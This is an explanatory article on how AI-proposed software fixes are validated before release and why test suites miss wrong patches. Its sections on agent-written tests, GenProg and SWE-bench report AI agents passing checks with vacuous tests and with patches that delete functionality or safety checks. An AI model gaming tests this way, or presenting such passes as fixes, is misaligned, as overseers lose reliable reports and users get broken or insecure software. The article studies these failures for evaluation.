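# How AI-proposed fixes are tested before release, and what the tests miss

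## How a proposed fix is checked before release

Automated program repair uses software to write fixes for other software. The fault may be an ordinary bug, a security hole or a malfunction in a running system. A repair tool produces a code change, called a candidate patch until a person or program accepts it. An automated loop then builds the program with the patch, replays the failure and runs tests. If the patch fails, the tool tries again. Patches that pass move forward, often to a human reviewer.

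The loop of generating and testing fixes goes back to 2009. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) describes a method that evolved variants of faulty C programs by deleting, inserting and swapping statements until one variant passed every test. The search could only reuse statements already in the program, and its only feedback was a score for the tests passed. A language model can write code that the program never contained and can read the error message from a failed attempt. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 systems, including some in which the model also chooses the next step instead of following a script.

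### From failure report to accepted patch

Researchers call this design "generate and validate". *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into locating the fault, generating patches and validating them, but in practice there are more steps.

Checking a proposed fix starts with a failure report. For a memory fault in C or C++, the report often comes from fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs until one crashes it. The report includes the input that triggers the vulnerability, called the proof-of-concept input or PoC, and the output of a sanitizer, instrumentation that makes a program stop and report when it misuses memory. For other bugs, the report may be a user's description or a failing test. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila,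 Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based bot at Meta that collects the details of a failing test, looks for the code change that broke it and tries to screen out tests that fail only now and then, before the company's repair agent gets the case. In a running system, the report can also be that an environment predicate, a true-or-false condition on the system's state such as "all services respond", has become false.

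The repair system next looks for the code to edit, which is often not where the program crashed. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its repair agent, describes a crash report that showed a heap buffer overflow (an access past the end of a block of memory), when the real mistake was in how the program kept track of XML elements during parsing. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which roughly 60% of fixes changed a function on the crash stack, the chain of function calls active at the moment of the crash, and the rest changed code elsewhere. The paper's own system, Kumushi, therefore mutates the PoC for up to 12 hours to produce related inputs that also crash the program, and records which functions run before each crash. It adds other functions that static analysis links to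 the crash, then gives the model the 20 most suspicious ones.

The model then edits the code. Kumushi lets it read the project freely and gives it a fresh copy to change with a tool that replaces one string with another. Meta's engineers settled on a similar search-and-replace format because their models made up line numbers when they had to write standard patch files. Right after the edit, the system builds the code and discards candidates that do not compile. Kumushi builds with a sanitizer enabled so that later checks can detect memory misuse.

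Next, the loop replays the failure. For a vulnerability, it runs the patched program on the PoC and watches for a crash. For other bugs, it runs a reproduction test, which must fail before the fix and pass after it. Agents that write their own tests sometimes skip the check that the test fails before the fix. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a date-formatting routine that handles locales wrongly. An agent edits the routine and writes a test that the output is a string. The test passes, but it would also have passed on the buggy code. Xu and Wu replayed agents' passing checks on the original code. Of the 2,548 they could compare, 46.0% did not distinguish the fixed program from the buggy one. In 23.8% of the runs without added feedback, the agent submitted a patch with no stronger positive evidence than such checks.

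Regression tests are tests that passed before the fix and must still pass after it. A repair loop needs them because a reproduction test alone is very easy to satisfy. Weimer and colleagues show this with a small program that computes greatest common divisors. Given 0 and 55, it prints the right answer, 55, and then loops forever. One variant prints the second number and exits, which passes the reproduction test. But given 1071 and 1029, it prints 1029 instead of 21, so a single regression test on that pair is enough to reject it.

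Most projects check a proposed fix by running their existing test suite. How well this works depends on whether any test runs the changed code and whether that test contains an assertion, a statement of the expected result, that would fail if the code behaved wrongly. These two conditions are easy to confuse. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a test can execute a changed statement without checking the behaviour it affects.

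Some loops add more checks. Integration checks test the changed part together with the components that depend on it, and at Meta continuous integration runs tests across the relevant parts of the codebase. CodeMender uses static analysis (examining code without running it), fuzzing, differential testing (running two versions on the same inputs and comparing the results) and a second language model that checks the differences between old and new code for regressions. Meta also uses a model as a judge, which it trained to catch patches that make the test pass in an inappropriate way. Kumushi's loop uses only the build, the PoC and the project's tests. *ContraFix* (2026) describes a loop with those three checks plus variants of the PoC that cause the same crash.

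When a check fails, its output goes back to the model. ContraFix passes the failed patch, the diagnostics and the earlier analysis into the next round. The system in *MemRepair* (2026) can revise the patch at the same spot or use the new evidence to look for the fault elsewhere. This feedback seems to help a good deal. On Meta's benchmark of 123 real test failures, the agent solved 28.5% of cases on its own and 42.3% with feedback from static analysis and test output, over an average of 11.8 rounds.

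The rounds need a limit, since a model can keep failing indefinitely. Kumushi allows 150 turns. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the first three or four repair steps brought most of the achievable gain. The study tested low-cost models on writing code, writing tests and translating code between languages, so the result may not apply to stronger models or to bug fixing.

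Kumushi stops the first time a candidate patch passes all three checks. Google applies much the same rule in a live service that combines CodeMender with OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing programme for open-source projects. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), a patch must compile, resolve the crash and break no functionality tests, and during the beta phase Google engineers also review it before the project's maintainers see it. The model may have made many attempts by then, and no automated step in such a loop prevents damage that the checks do not cover.

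### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A plausible patch is a candidate that passes every check the loop runs, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch removes the defect and keeps all intended behaviour. An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct. *ComPass* (2026) gives the usual explanation for overfitting, which is that test suites cover only part of what a program can do.

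Recent models still produce plausible patches, meaning ones that pass the tests, that are wrong. *BRIEF* (2026) tested repair agents on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and used manual inspection and comparison with the developers' fixes to decide which plausible patches were correct. An agent called RepairAgent, running on the model GPT-6-Luna, produced 74 plausible patches, of which 59 were correct. When it received a checked repair plan before writing, it produced 336, of which 256 were correct. The number of wrong patches that passed also rose from 15 to 80, and their share of the plausible patches rose from 20% to 24%.

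Any such count depends on an oracle, the means of deciding whether an observed behaviour is right. An assertion, a crash detector, a reference program or a person can serve as one. Researchers often rely on a reference patch, which is a trusted and usually human-written fix. ComPass and Zhang and colleagues both define a correct patch as one equivalent in meaning to the developers' fix. This definition is convenient for benchmarks but probably too narrow. Wu and colleagues note that two valid fixes can treat an input differently when the requirements don't specify how to handle it, and Wang and colleagues cite studies in which a significant fraction of developers' own patches failed to address the underlying defect.

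A check can accept an incorrect patch (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). A false rejection can occur when a test requires the exact error message that the reference patch happens to print. For a fixed set of patches, adding tests can remove patches from the group that passes but cannot add any. Whether the newly rejected patches are faulty depends on whether the added tests check for the correct behavior.

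An incorrect patch may leave the defect in place or cause a side effect, which is a change in behaviour or state that the fix did not need and nobody asked for. Side effects are different from unneeded edits. Models sometimes reformat or reorganise code near the fault, which adds to the reviewer's work and risks a regression, but the program may well behave as before. Even a very small edit, however, can remove a whole piece of functionality.

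### A wrong patch that passes: the OpenSC case

*DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) describes such a case in OpenSC, an open-source library for smart cards. One function in the library takes a name and converts part of it to a number, using a routine that returns zero when it succeeds. The function then creates a file record and stores it in an array at the position given by the number. The vulnerable code doesn't check whether that position is inside the array, so a name that converts to too large a number makes the program write outside the array and crash.

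The developers' patch adds the missing upper bound. The wrong patch also adds a bound, but sets it one too low, which excludes the last valid value. Worse, it negates the conversion routine's result. The routine returns zero on success, so the negation turns "stop if the conversion failed" into "stop if the conversion succeeded", and the function now rejects every name it can convert. The crash goes away because the crashing name is one of these, and the function rejects it before comparing the number with the bound.

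| Input | Vulnerable program | Developers' patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that converts to a number outside the array | Crashes | Rejects the name | Rejects the name |
| Valid name, number within the array | Creates the file | Creates the file | Rejects the name |

Both patches build, pass the project's tests and stop the crash, so a loop with only those checks would accept either one. The wrong patch breaks the program's ability to produce a file from a valid name, and no test in the project checked for that. The greatest-common-divisor example differs because someone had written down the expected answer, 21.

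A valid name is a benign input, meaning one that the unpatched program handles without crashing. Sarker and Lahiri's method is to run the old and new programs on such inputs and compare what they do. (They reserve the word "plausible" for patches that show no difference in this comparison, which is a narrower use than the common one.)

Sarker and Lahiri produced the wrong patch without a language model, by mechanically altering the developers' patch with operations such as negating a condition or shifting a bound by one. The case is therefore good evidence about what these checks let through, but it doesn't show how often a model makes this mistake.

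### Failure, cause and everything else

A single "pass" tends to combine three questions that need different checks: whether the reported failure is gone, whether its cause is gone, and whether the fix changed only what it had to.

Replaying the PoC or running a sound reproduction test answers the question about the reported failure, at least for that input in that environment.

It is harder to check whether a patch fixes the underlying cause. A patch can add a check at the line where the program crashed but leave the underlying mistake reachable by another route. Wang and colleagues call this a symptom fix, as opposed to a root-cause fix, which repairs the defect itself. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system in which one agent patches a vulnerability and another then attacks the patched program. The system was tested on 101 vulnerabilities in C/C++ and Java software. In 41% of runs, after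 the patch had blocked the original exploit, the attacking agent found a different one that worked on the same vulnerability. A test that replayed only the original exploit would have missed these.

For everything else, repair loops rely on regression tests and integration checks, and in running systems on environment predicates. Validation coverage is the share of potentially affected behaviour that these checks both exercise and judge. The wrong OpenSC patch does well on the other two counts, because it removes the reported crash and stops any name that converts successfully from reaching the array with a bad index. But the patched function no longer creates files for valid names, and the project's validation coverage of that behaviour was zero.

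## What passing the checks proves, in theory

How much to trust a patch that passes the checks depends on how often the checks let wrong patches through and on what share of the candidate patches were wrong before testing.

### The chance that a passing patch is correct

Let c be the share of candidate patches that are correct, t the chance that a correct patch passes the checks, and e the chance that an incorrect one passes. Correct patches that pass then make up c·t of all candidates, and incorrect patches that pass make up (1 − c)·e. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a passing patch is correct is

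c·t / (c·t + (1 − c)·e)

Suppose a loop checks 1,000 candidate patches, and its checks pass 95% of the correct ones (t = 0.95) and 20% of the incorrect ones (e = 0.2). If half of the candidates are correct, 475 correct and 100 incorrect patches pass, so 83% of the passing patches are correct. If only a tenth are correct, 95 correct and 180 incorrect patches pass, so only 35% of the passing patches are correct. A team that moves its repair tool from easy bugs to hard ones could therefore find that most of the patches it accepts are wrong, even though its test suite hasn't changed.

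The formula also gives a target for the checks. If a team wants 95% of its accepted patches to be correct and t is 0.95, e can be as high as 5% when half the candidates are correct, but only about 0.6% when a tenth are.

People easily confuse e with the share of accepted patches that are wrong, partly because researchers call both the "false positive rate". In the example, e is always 20%, but the share of accepted patches that are wrong is 17% in the first case and 65% in the second. Benchmark results usually give this share. For example, 24% of RepairAgent's plausible patches were wrong when it worked from a checked plan, but one can't calculate e from that figure without also knowing how many incorrect candidates the tests rejected.

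Stricter checks tend to accept fewer correct solutions (a lower t) as well as fewer incorrect ones (a lower e). In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), adding generated tests to a set of programming problems cut the average e from 6.67% to 1.64%, but the average t fell from 100% to about 87%. If a tenth of the candidates were correct, the added tests would, at those averages, raise the share of accepted solutions that are correct from about 62% to 86%, but they would also reject about one correct solution in eight. Some of the rejected solutions may have had bugs that the older tests missed, in which case the added tests rejected fewer correct solutions than these figures suggest.

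In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), an agent that made one attempt per issue resolved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects. When a language model judged each patch and rejected those it scored below 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent had no second try. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the filter did harm, since this measure treats a wrong patch and no patch as equally bad. For a team about to release a fix, no patch is often much better than a wrong one.

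### What repeated attempts do

Most loops try again after a failure. For a single bug, if the attempts are independent, retrying doesn't change the chance that the accepted patch is correct. On each attempt, the loop accepts a correct patch with probability c·t and an incorrect one with probability (1 − c)·e, and it stops at the first patch it accepts. The ratio of these two probabilities is the same on every attempt.

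Iyengar derives the exact result. Write s for the chance that an attempt passes, so s = c·t + (1 − c)·e. The chance that the loop has accepted a correct patch after n attempts is

(c·t / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor is the formula above. The second is the chance that at least one attempt has passed, which approaches 1 as n grows. The product therefore approaches the first factor but can't exceed it, no matter how large n is.

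Across a mix of easy and hard bugs, though, retries make accepted patches less reliable. Suppose there are 1,000 bugs, half of them easy (c = 0.6) and half hard (c = 0.02), and that every correct patch passes the checks (t = 1), as does one in ten incorrect patches (e = 0.1).

| | Accepted | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, easy bugs | 320 | 300 | 20 | 94% |
| One attempt, hard bugs | 59 | 10 | 49 | 17% |
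| **One attempt, all bugs** | **379** | **310** | **69** | **82%** |
| Up to ten attempts, easy bugs | 500 | 469 | 31 | 94% |
| Up to ten attempts, hard bugs | 358 | 61 | 297 | 17% |
| **Up to ten attempts, all bugs** | **858** | **530** | **328** | **62%** |

Within each group, the share of passing patches that are correct stays constant. The overall share falls because nearly all the easy bugs are closed after a few attempts, and almost every patch accepted after that is for a hard bug, where five in six passing patches are wrong. The nine extra attempts add 220 correct fixes and 259 wrong ones.

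The number of attempts is therefore evidence about whether a patch is correct. In this example, a patch that passes on the first attempt is correct 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the third attempt and 17% for the tenth. A reviewer who sees just the final patch and a passing test run can't tell how many attempts it took.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this effect in real data in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They had language models attempt small Python tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, many times. They used the benchmarks' ordinary tests as the checker, and much larger test sets for the same tasks to determine which of the passing solutions were correct. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. They attributed this to the tasks, most of which were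 either easy or hard for a given model.

Their simple model of the process has the same form as the table above. They measured values for Llama 3.1 8B and found that 58% of tasks are easy (Llama is right 87% of the time), 42% are hard (13%), and the tests accept a quarter of incorrect solutions. With these values, the formula gives 84% of accepted solutions as correct after one attempt, falling towards 72% as attempts continue.

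Whether more attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution a benefit of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed, and did not count computing time. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. In the table's example, if a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is three attempts, and ten is worse than one. The wrong share rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

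They also found that weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often. For some of these models, a passing solution was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of retrying could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

Later work mostly supports these results. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to re-examine answers to maths problems that an automatic checker had accepted. The experts judged 28% of the answers accepted on the second attempt to be wrong, rising to 35% for the third or fourth attempt and 49% for the fifth to eighth. Two language models that judged the same kind of answers found the same trend, but the share they marked wrong was only about a quarter to a half of the experts' figure. The percentages don't carry over from maths answers to patches, but accepted patches are probably also more likely to be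 wrong when the model needed more attempts.

Real software issues also seem to split into easy and hard. Iyengar looked at the results of 175 systems on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Every system failed on the same 26 issues, and 67 issues were each resolved by fewer than 5% of the systems. If a loop keeps retrying on issues like these, nearly anything it accepts will be wrong.

Iyengar reports that on HumanEval, the chance that an incorrect solution passes the ordinary tests (e) rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding about weaker models, which concerns the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are presumably subtler. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time with e = 0.31 and another is right 10% of the time with e = 0.015.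 If all correct solutions pass, 97% of the first model's accepted solutions are correct, compared with 88% of the second's. Because e depends on the model, a team has to measure it again whenever it changes the model that writes the patches.

Repeating the check can be as unhelpful as repeating the attempt. A deterministic test suite gives the same verdict every time. Language-model judges vary, but they often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance rate for correct answers (t) from 93.1% to 95.5%, and for wrong answers (e) from 50.7% to 53.4%. Extra votes increase the share of accepted answers that are correct only if they raise the ratio of t to e, and here they slightly reduced it. They did help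 on GPQA, a set of science questions, where they cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that the shape of the checker's ROC curve, which plots t against e for every possible threshold, determines how accurate resampling is on a given problem. If the checker is a judge that gives scores, developers can choose a point on the curve by adjusting the threshold. A pass-or-fail test suite has only one point, and moving it requires changing the tests.

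All of this assumes that attempts are independent. Repair loops break that assumption when they feed the output of a failed check back to the model. The feedback may help the model understand the bug, which raises c, or help it fit the tests, which raises e. We can't tell from the formula which effect is larger.

### What a test needs in order to catch a fault

For a test suite, e depends on what the tests run and what they assert. *Goal-Oriented Mutation Testing with Focal Methods* (2018) lists four conditions that a test must meet to reveal a fault:

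1. It reaches the faulty code.
2. The faulty code puts the program into a wrong state, for example by storing a wrong value.
3. The wrong state carries through to the output.
4. The test has an assertion that fails on the wrong output.

Testing researchers call this the RIPR model, for reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. If any of the four conditions isn't met, the test passes despite the fault. *Goal-Oriented Mutation Testing* appeared well before language models wrote patches, but the conditions don't depend on who wrote the code.

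Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, measures only the first condition. A short example shows how little that can mean. A shop's program works out refunds by subtracting a fee from the price. When the fee is larger than the price, the refund comes out negative, so a repair tool adds two lines that should turn negative amounts into zero. It gets the limit wrong:

```python
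def refund(price, fee):
    amount = price - fee
    if amount < 10:
        amount = 0
    return amount
```

The reproduction test asserts that `refund(20, 25)` returns 0. It fails on the old program, which returns −5, and passes on the patched program. It also runs all five lines, so line coverage is 100%. But with the patch, any customer owed less than 10 now gets nothing.

The test reaches the faulty comparison, but −5 is below both the faulty limit of 10 and the correct limit of 0, so the program never enters a wrong state. Only a test in which the price exceeds the fee by less than 10 can expose the fault. *Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) works out such conditions for a program that returns the smaller of two numbers. In one faulty version, every possible test runs the faulty line, but the output is wrong only when the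 second number is larger than the first.

Branch coverage is somewhat stricter, since it requires the tests to exercise both outcomes of every decision. Adding a test that `refund(50, 10)` returns 40 achieves this for the refund function, but both tests pass with the fault still in the code.

The later conditions can fail too. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) cites earlier work in which tests missed faults mainly because wrong states never reached the output. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) points out that a test can pass even when the program's final state is largely wrong, if the assertion checks only a part that is still right.

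### Mutation score

Mutation testing measures more of the four conditions. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, usually leaving out those that behave exactly like the original. To kill a mutant, a test has to reach the change, be affected by it, and assert on the result.

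For the refund function, one mutant might return 0 whatever the input. The reproduction test alone doesn't kill it, which shows that no test yet requires a refund above 0. The second test does kill it. Another mutant might change the limit from 10 to 9 and survive both tests. To kill it, a tester needs a case where the refund should be exactly 9, such as `refund(20, 11)`.

The result depends on where the expected value comes from. A tester who works from the shop's rules writes 9, and the test fails on the patched program, exposing the fault. A tester or a model that runs the patched program and copies its output writes 0. That test also kills the mutant and raises the mutation score, but it will fail if someone later corrects the fault. A high score means that the tests are good at detecting changes to the program's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right.

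Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how large this problem can be. They collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five language models and had a model generate tests from the faulty code. From these tests they assembled small suites that matched the full set on line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. They counted a fault as triggered if a test made the faulty program's output differ from that of a trusted reference program, and as detected if the test's assertion also caught it. The suites triggered 32.9% of the faults when chosen for line coverage, 38.9% for branch coverage and 32.2% for mutation score, but detected only 1–2% of the faults.

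Hamidi and colleagues kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of their tests triggered, and only the hardest one for each task and model, so these figures don't estimate e for ordinary patches. The large gap between triggering and detecting is more informative, since it comes from the assertions. When the researchers hid the faulty code and had a model write the assertions from the task description, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. A repair agent that writes tests by looking at its own patch is in much the same position as the model that saw the faulty code.

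Researchers have argued for years about how well coverage and mutation score predict whether a test suite will detect real bugs. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites Inozemtseva and Holmes's well-known finding that coverage does not correlate strongly with effectiveness among suites of the same size, and treats mutation analysis as the stronger criterion. But Papadakis and colleagues found a similar weakness in mutation score when they studied real bugs.

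*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated both studies with 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Among suites from the same model, the correlation between coverage and bugs found was typically below 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. Coverage and mutation score were more useful for comparing models, provided the models had seen correct code when writing the tests. When the models had seen the buggy code, coverage was no longer reliable.

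For automated repair, this suggests generating regression tests from the unfixed program. Apart from the bug, that program mostly behaves as intended, so its outputs are reasonable expected values. It also makes sense to look at mutants of the functions the patch changes, because an average over the whole project mostly reflects code outside the patch. Even then, a good score may be misleading, since Hamidi and colleagues found signs that standard mutants resemble human mistakes more closely than they resemble language models' mistakes.

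### What a clean test run says about the failure rate

Random testing gives a more direct guarantee, under strict conditions. Suppose a patched program fails on a share p of the inputs it receives in use. If a tester draws n of those inputs at random and can recognise every failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 300 trials the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%.

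A regression suite of 3,000 passing tests doesn't justify the same claim, because nobody drew the tests at random. Developers write them for features they are working on, edge cases they think of and bugs that users have reported, so some behaviour gets dozens of similar tests and some gets none. A single random call with a valid name, for example, would have exposed the wrong OpenSC patch. A well-chosen test can also reveal as much as thousands of random ones. In the refund example, one test at 9 would reveal more than any number of tests on large refunds. The suite is still evidence, but there is no sound way to turn the number of tests into a failure rate.

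Retries weaken the bound even when the inputs are random. With 600 trials, a patch that fails on 0.5% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing them all. If a loop produces ten such patches independently and tries them in turn, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. To keep 95% confidence over ten attempts, the tester has to loosen the bound from 3/n to about 5.3/n. Alternatively, the tester can keep the 3/n bound by drawing fresh inputs after the loop has settled on a patch.

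Security adds another difficulty, because attackers choose their inputs. Even if ordinary users would trigger a failure only once in ten million requests, an attacker can send that one request on purpose.

The same arithmetic can help a team estimate e. The team can collect patches that it knows to be wrong and run its checks on them. If none of 300 passes, e is probably below 1% for wrong patches of that kind. How well this estimate applies to the model's real mistakes depends on how closely they resemble the collected patches.

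### What a proof adds

Tests cover only some inputs, whereas a formal proof covers all of them. A person or tool first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A proof checker then accepts the program only if it comes with a logical argument that it meets the specification on every input. For the property in the specification, e is zero, so every accepted patch has that property even if good candidates are rare.

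Retries then become harmless, as Stroebl and colleagues note. A checker may run out of time and reject a correct patch, but the loop can try again. If the specification captured everything that matters about the 1,000 bugs in the table, ten attempts would yield about 591 accepted patches, all correct. That is more than the 530 correct patches under imperfect tests, because a wrong patch no longer ends the search early. In practice, proof checkers have succeeded with language models mainly in maths. Stroebl and colleagues list 20 papers that use some form of checker, and all eight that rely on proof checkers are about maths. The papers about code mostly use unit tests or model judges.

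The difficulty is in writing a complete specification. "A refund is never negative" is a natural specification for the refund bug, but the wrong patch satisfies it, and so does a program that always returns 0. A complete specification would require the refund to equal the price minus the fee when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. This rules out the wrong patch, but it practically repeats the function. Nobody has written a specification that complete for a large program, and teams tend to prove narrower properties, such as that the program never writes outside an array. The wrong OpenSC patch might well satisfy that property, because it does prevent the bad write.

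Equivalence checking avoids some of this work by using the old program as the specification. The tool tries to prove that two programs give the same output for every input. A fix has to change something, so the proof must leave out the inputs on which the old program was wrong. Formal definitions of regression-freedom use the same idea. For the refund function, the old and new results would have to agree wherever the old result was zero or more, a requirement that can be stated without describing how refunds work. The wrong patch fails for a price of 20 and a fee of 11, because the old program returns 9 and the new one returns 0.

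Someone still has to decide which inputs the fix may affect. If that set is too wide, the tool can miss side effects, and if it is too narrow, the tool rejects good patches. The patched program must also reproduce any other bugs in the old one. Large programs are hard to check in full, so many tools examine loops only up to a fixed number of rounds and use simplified models of files, networks and other services. A patch can also leave every output unchanged but make a function ten times slower, which can bring down the system that depends on it.

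## Re-testing bug fixes that had already passed

Researchers can find out how often accepted patches are wrong by putting them through a stronger check, which may be extra tests, a comparison with the developers' own fix, or a careful reading of the code.

### Patches that delete the feature

GenProg, a repair system that grew out of Weimer and colleagues' 2009 method, became well known after its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that figure in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

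The researchers first ran the patched programs on the original test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Of the 414 patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one input from the suite they had supposedly passed. Many of the test scripts did not check the output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0. PHP's test-running script was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could count as a pass.

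That left 110 plausible patches. Five were correct, and those five fixed 2 of the 105 defects. Two similar systems also produced few correct patches, with 4 out of 120 for RSRepair and 3 out of 54 for AE. These judgments are unusually reliable because Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the fault in every patch they called incorrect.

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single change that removed functionality by deleting code, returning early from a function, or exiting the program early. Typically, only the failing test used the faulty feature. Removing the feature made that test pass and caused no other test to fail.

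Some of the deleted code was there for safety. In libtiff, a check for integer overflow sometimes fired when it shouldn't have. The patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Other patches impaired everyday features, such as decompression in gzip. Some removed code that gave variables their starting values, so the program might pass its tests on one machine and fail on another. Others removed code that released memory, which replaced a memory error with a leak. The mildest case was probably a web server that now started up despite an unknown setting in its configuration file.

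To see how much GenProg's search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, by deleting statements, forcing a branch to go one way, or inserting an early return. Kali produced plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

They also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. Better tests kept wrong patches from being accepted but didn't lead to correct ones, because GenProg could rarely write a correct patch. In the earlier formula, c was close to zero, so most patches that passed even a fairly strict test suite would have been wrong.

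### Held-out tests

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, followed the machine-learning practice of holding back some data for evaluation. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for an introductory C course. Each assignment had two test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the requirements and one that the researchers generated from a reference solution. The repair tools could use one suite, and the researchers judged the resulting fixes with the other.

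GenProg's median patch passed every test the tool was given but only 75% of the held-out tests. The median for TrpAutoRepair (also called RSRepair) was also 75%. Such a patch is wrong but could still improve on the original program. When a program already passed most of its tests, though, the tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Most software in use is like this, with only a few bugs.

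The tools' patches got worse when they had fewer tests to work with. Patches guided by the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches guided by the generated tests did on the instructor's, which is a reason for caution about loops in which a model writes its own tests. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse than the students. The instructor's versions of the programs were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger software.

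Later results are more encouraging. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (2025) found that repair guided by visible tests now improves results on held-out tests on average, although some patches still overfit. Jinqiu Yang and colleagues (2017) showed that extra tests can help even without expected outputs. They ran patched programs on generated inputs, checked only for crashes and memory errors, and filtered out 321 of 427 overfitting patches from four tools, including GenProg, AE and Kali. This check would miss a patch that gives a wrong answer without crashing or causing a memory error.

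### What SWE-bench runs and what it leaves out

Much of the research on language models that fix bugs uses SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, or SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset. Each task pairs an issue with the pull request (a proposed code change) that the project's developers used to resolve it. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests.

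SWE-bench grades a patch by running reproduction tests (labeled fail-to-pass) and regression tests (labeled pass-to-pass). The patch has to pass all of them.

Both sets come only from the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so SWE-bench leaves out the project's other test files, even if they cover code that the model's patch affects. Developers tend to update the tests closest to their own fix, so a patch that edits a different part of the program may be checked by few relevant tests.

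Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured the effect of this gap. Three agents had produced 877 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers ran the projects' full test suites on all of them. They counted a patch as incorrect if it failed a test that the developers' fix passed, excluding unreliable tests and tests of code formatting. By this standard, 68 patches (7.8%) were incorrect. One of these, for the web framework Django, was meant to write session data in an older format, but it failed a test of the existing function that reads that format.

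A repair loop that runs the whole test suite would have caught these 68. To find errors that the full suite misses, Wang, Pradel and Liu built a tool called PatchDiff, which looks for differences in behaviour between a model's patch and the developers' fix. It works in four steps:

1. It finds functions that contain or lead to the patched code and that the project's own tests call directly. It keeps up to ten, preferring those closest to the patch.
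2. It shows a language model (GPT-4o-mini) both patches and asks for tests that pass with one and fail with the other.
3. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets two chances to correct it.
4. It runs each remaining test 20 times on both versions, and keeps the test only if it passes every time on one version and fails at least once on the other.

| Agent | Passed SWE-bench Verified | Failed the full developer tests | Behaved differently from the developers' fix |
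|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 91 (29.3%) |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 97 (32.2%) |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 72 (27.2%) |
| **All three** | **877** | **68 (7.8%)** | **260 (29.6%)** |

Of the 260 patches that behaved differently, 215 had passed every developer test. PatchDiff missed 23 of the 68 patches that had failed a developer test, so the true number of patches that behave differently is probably well above 260.

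### How the passing patches went wrong

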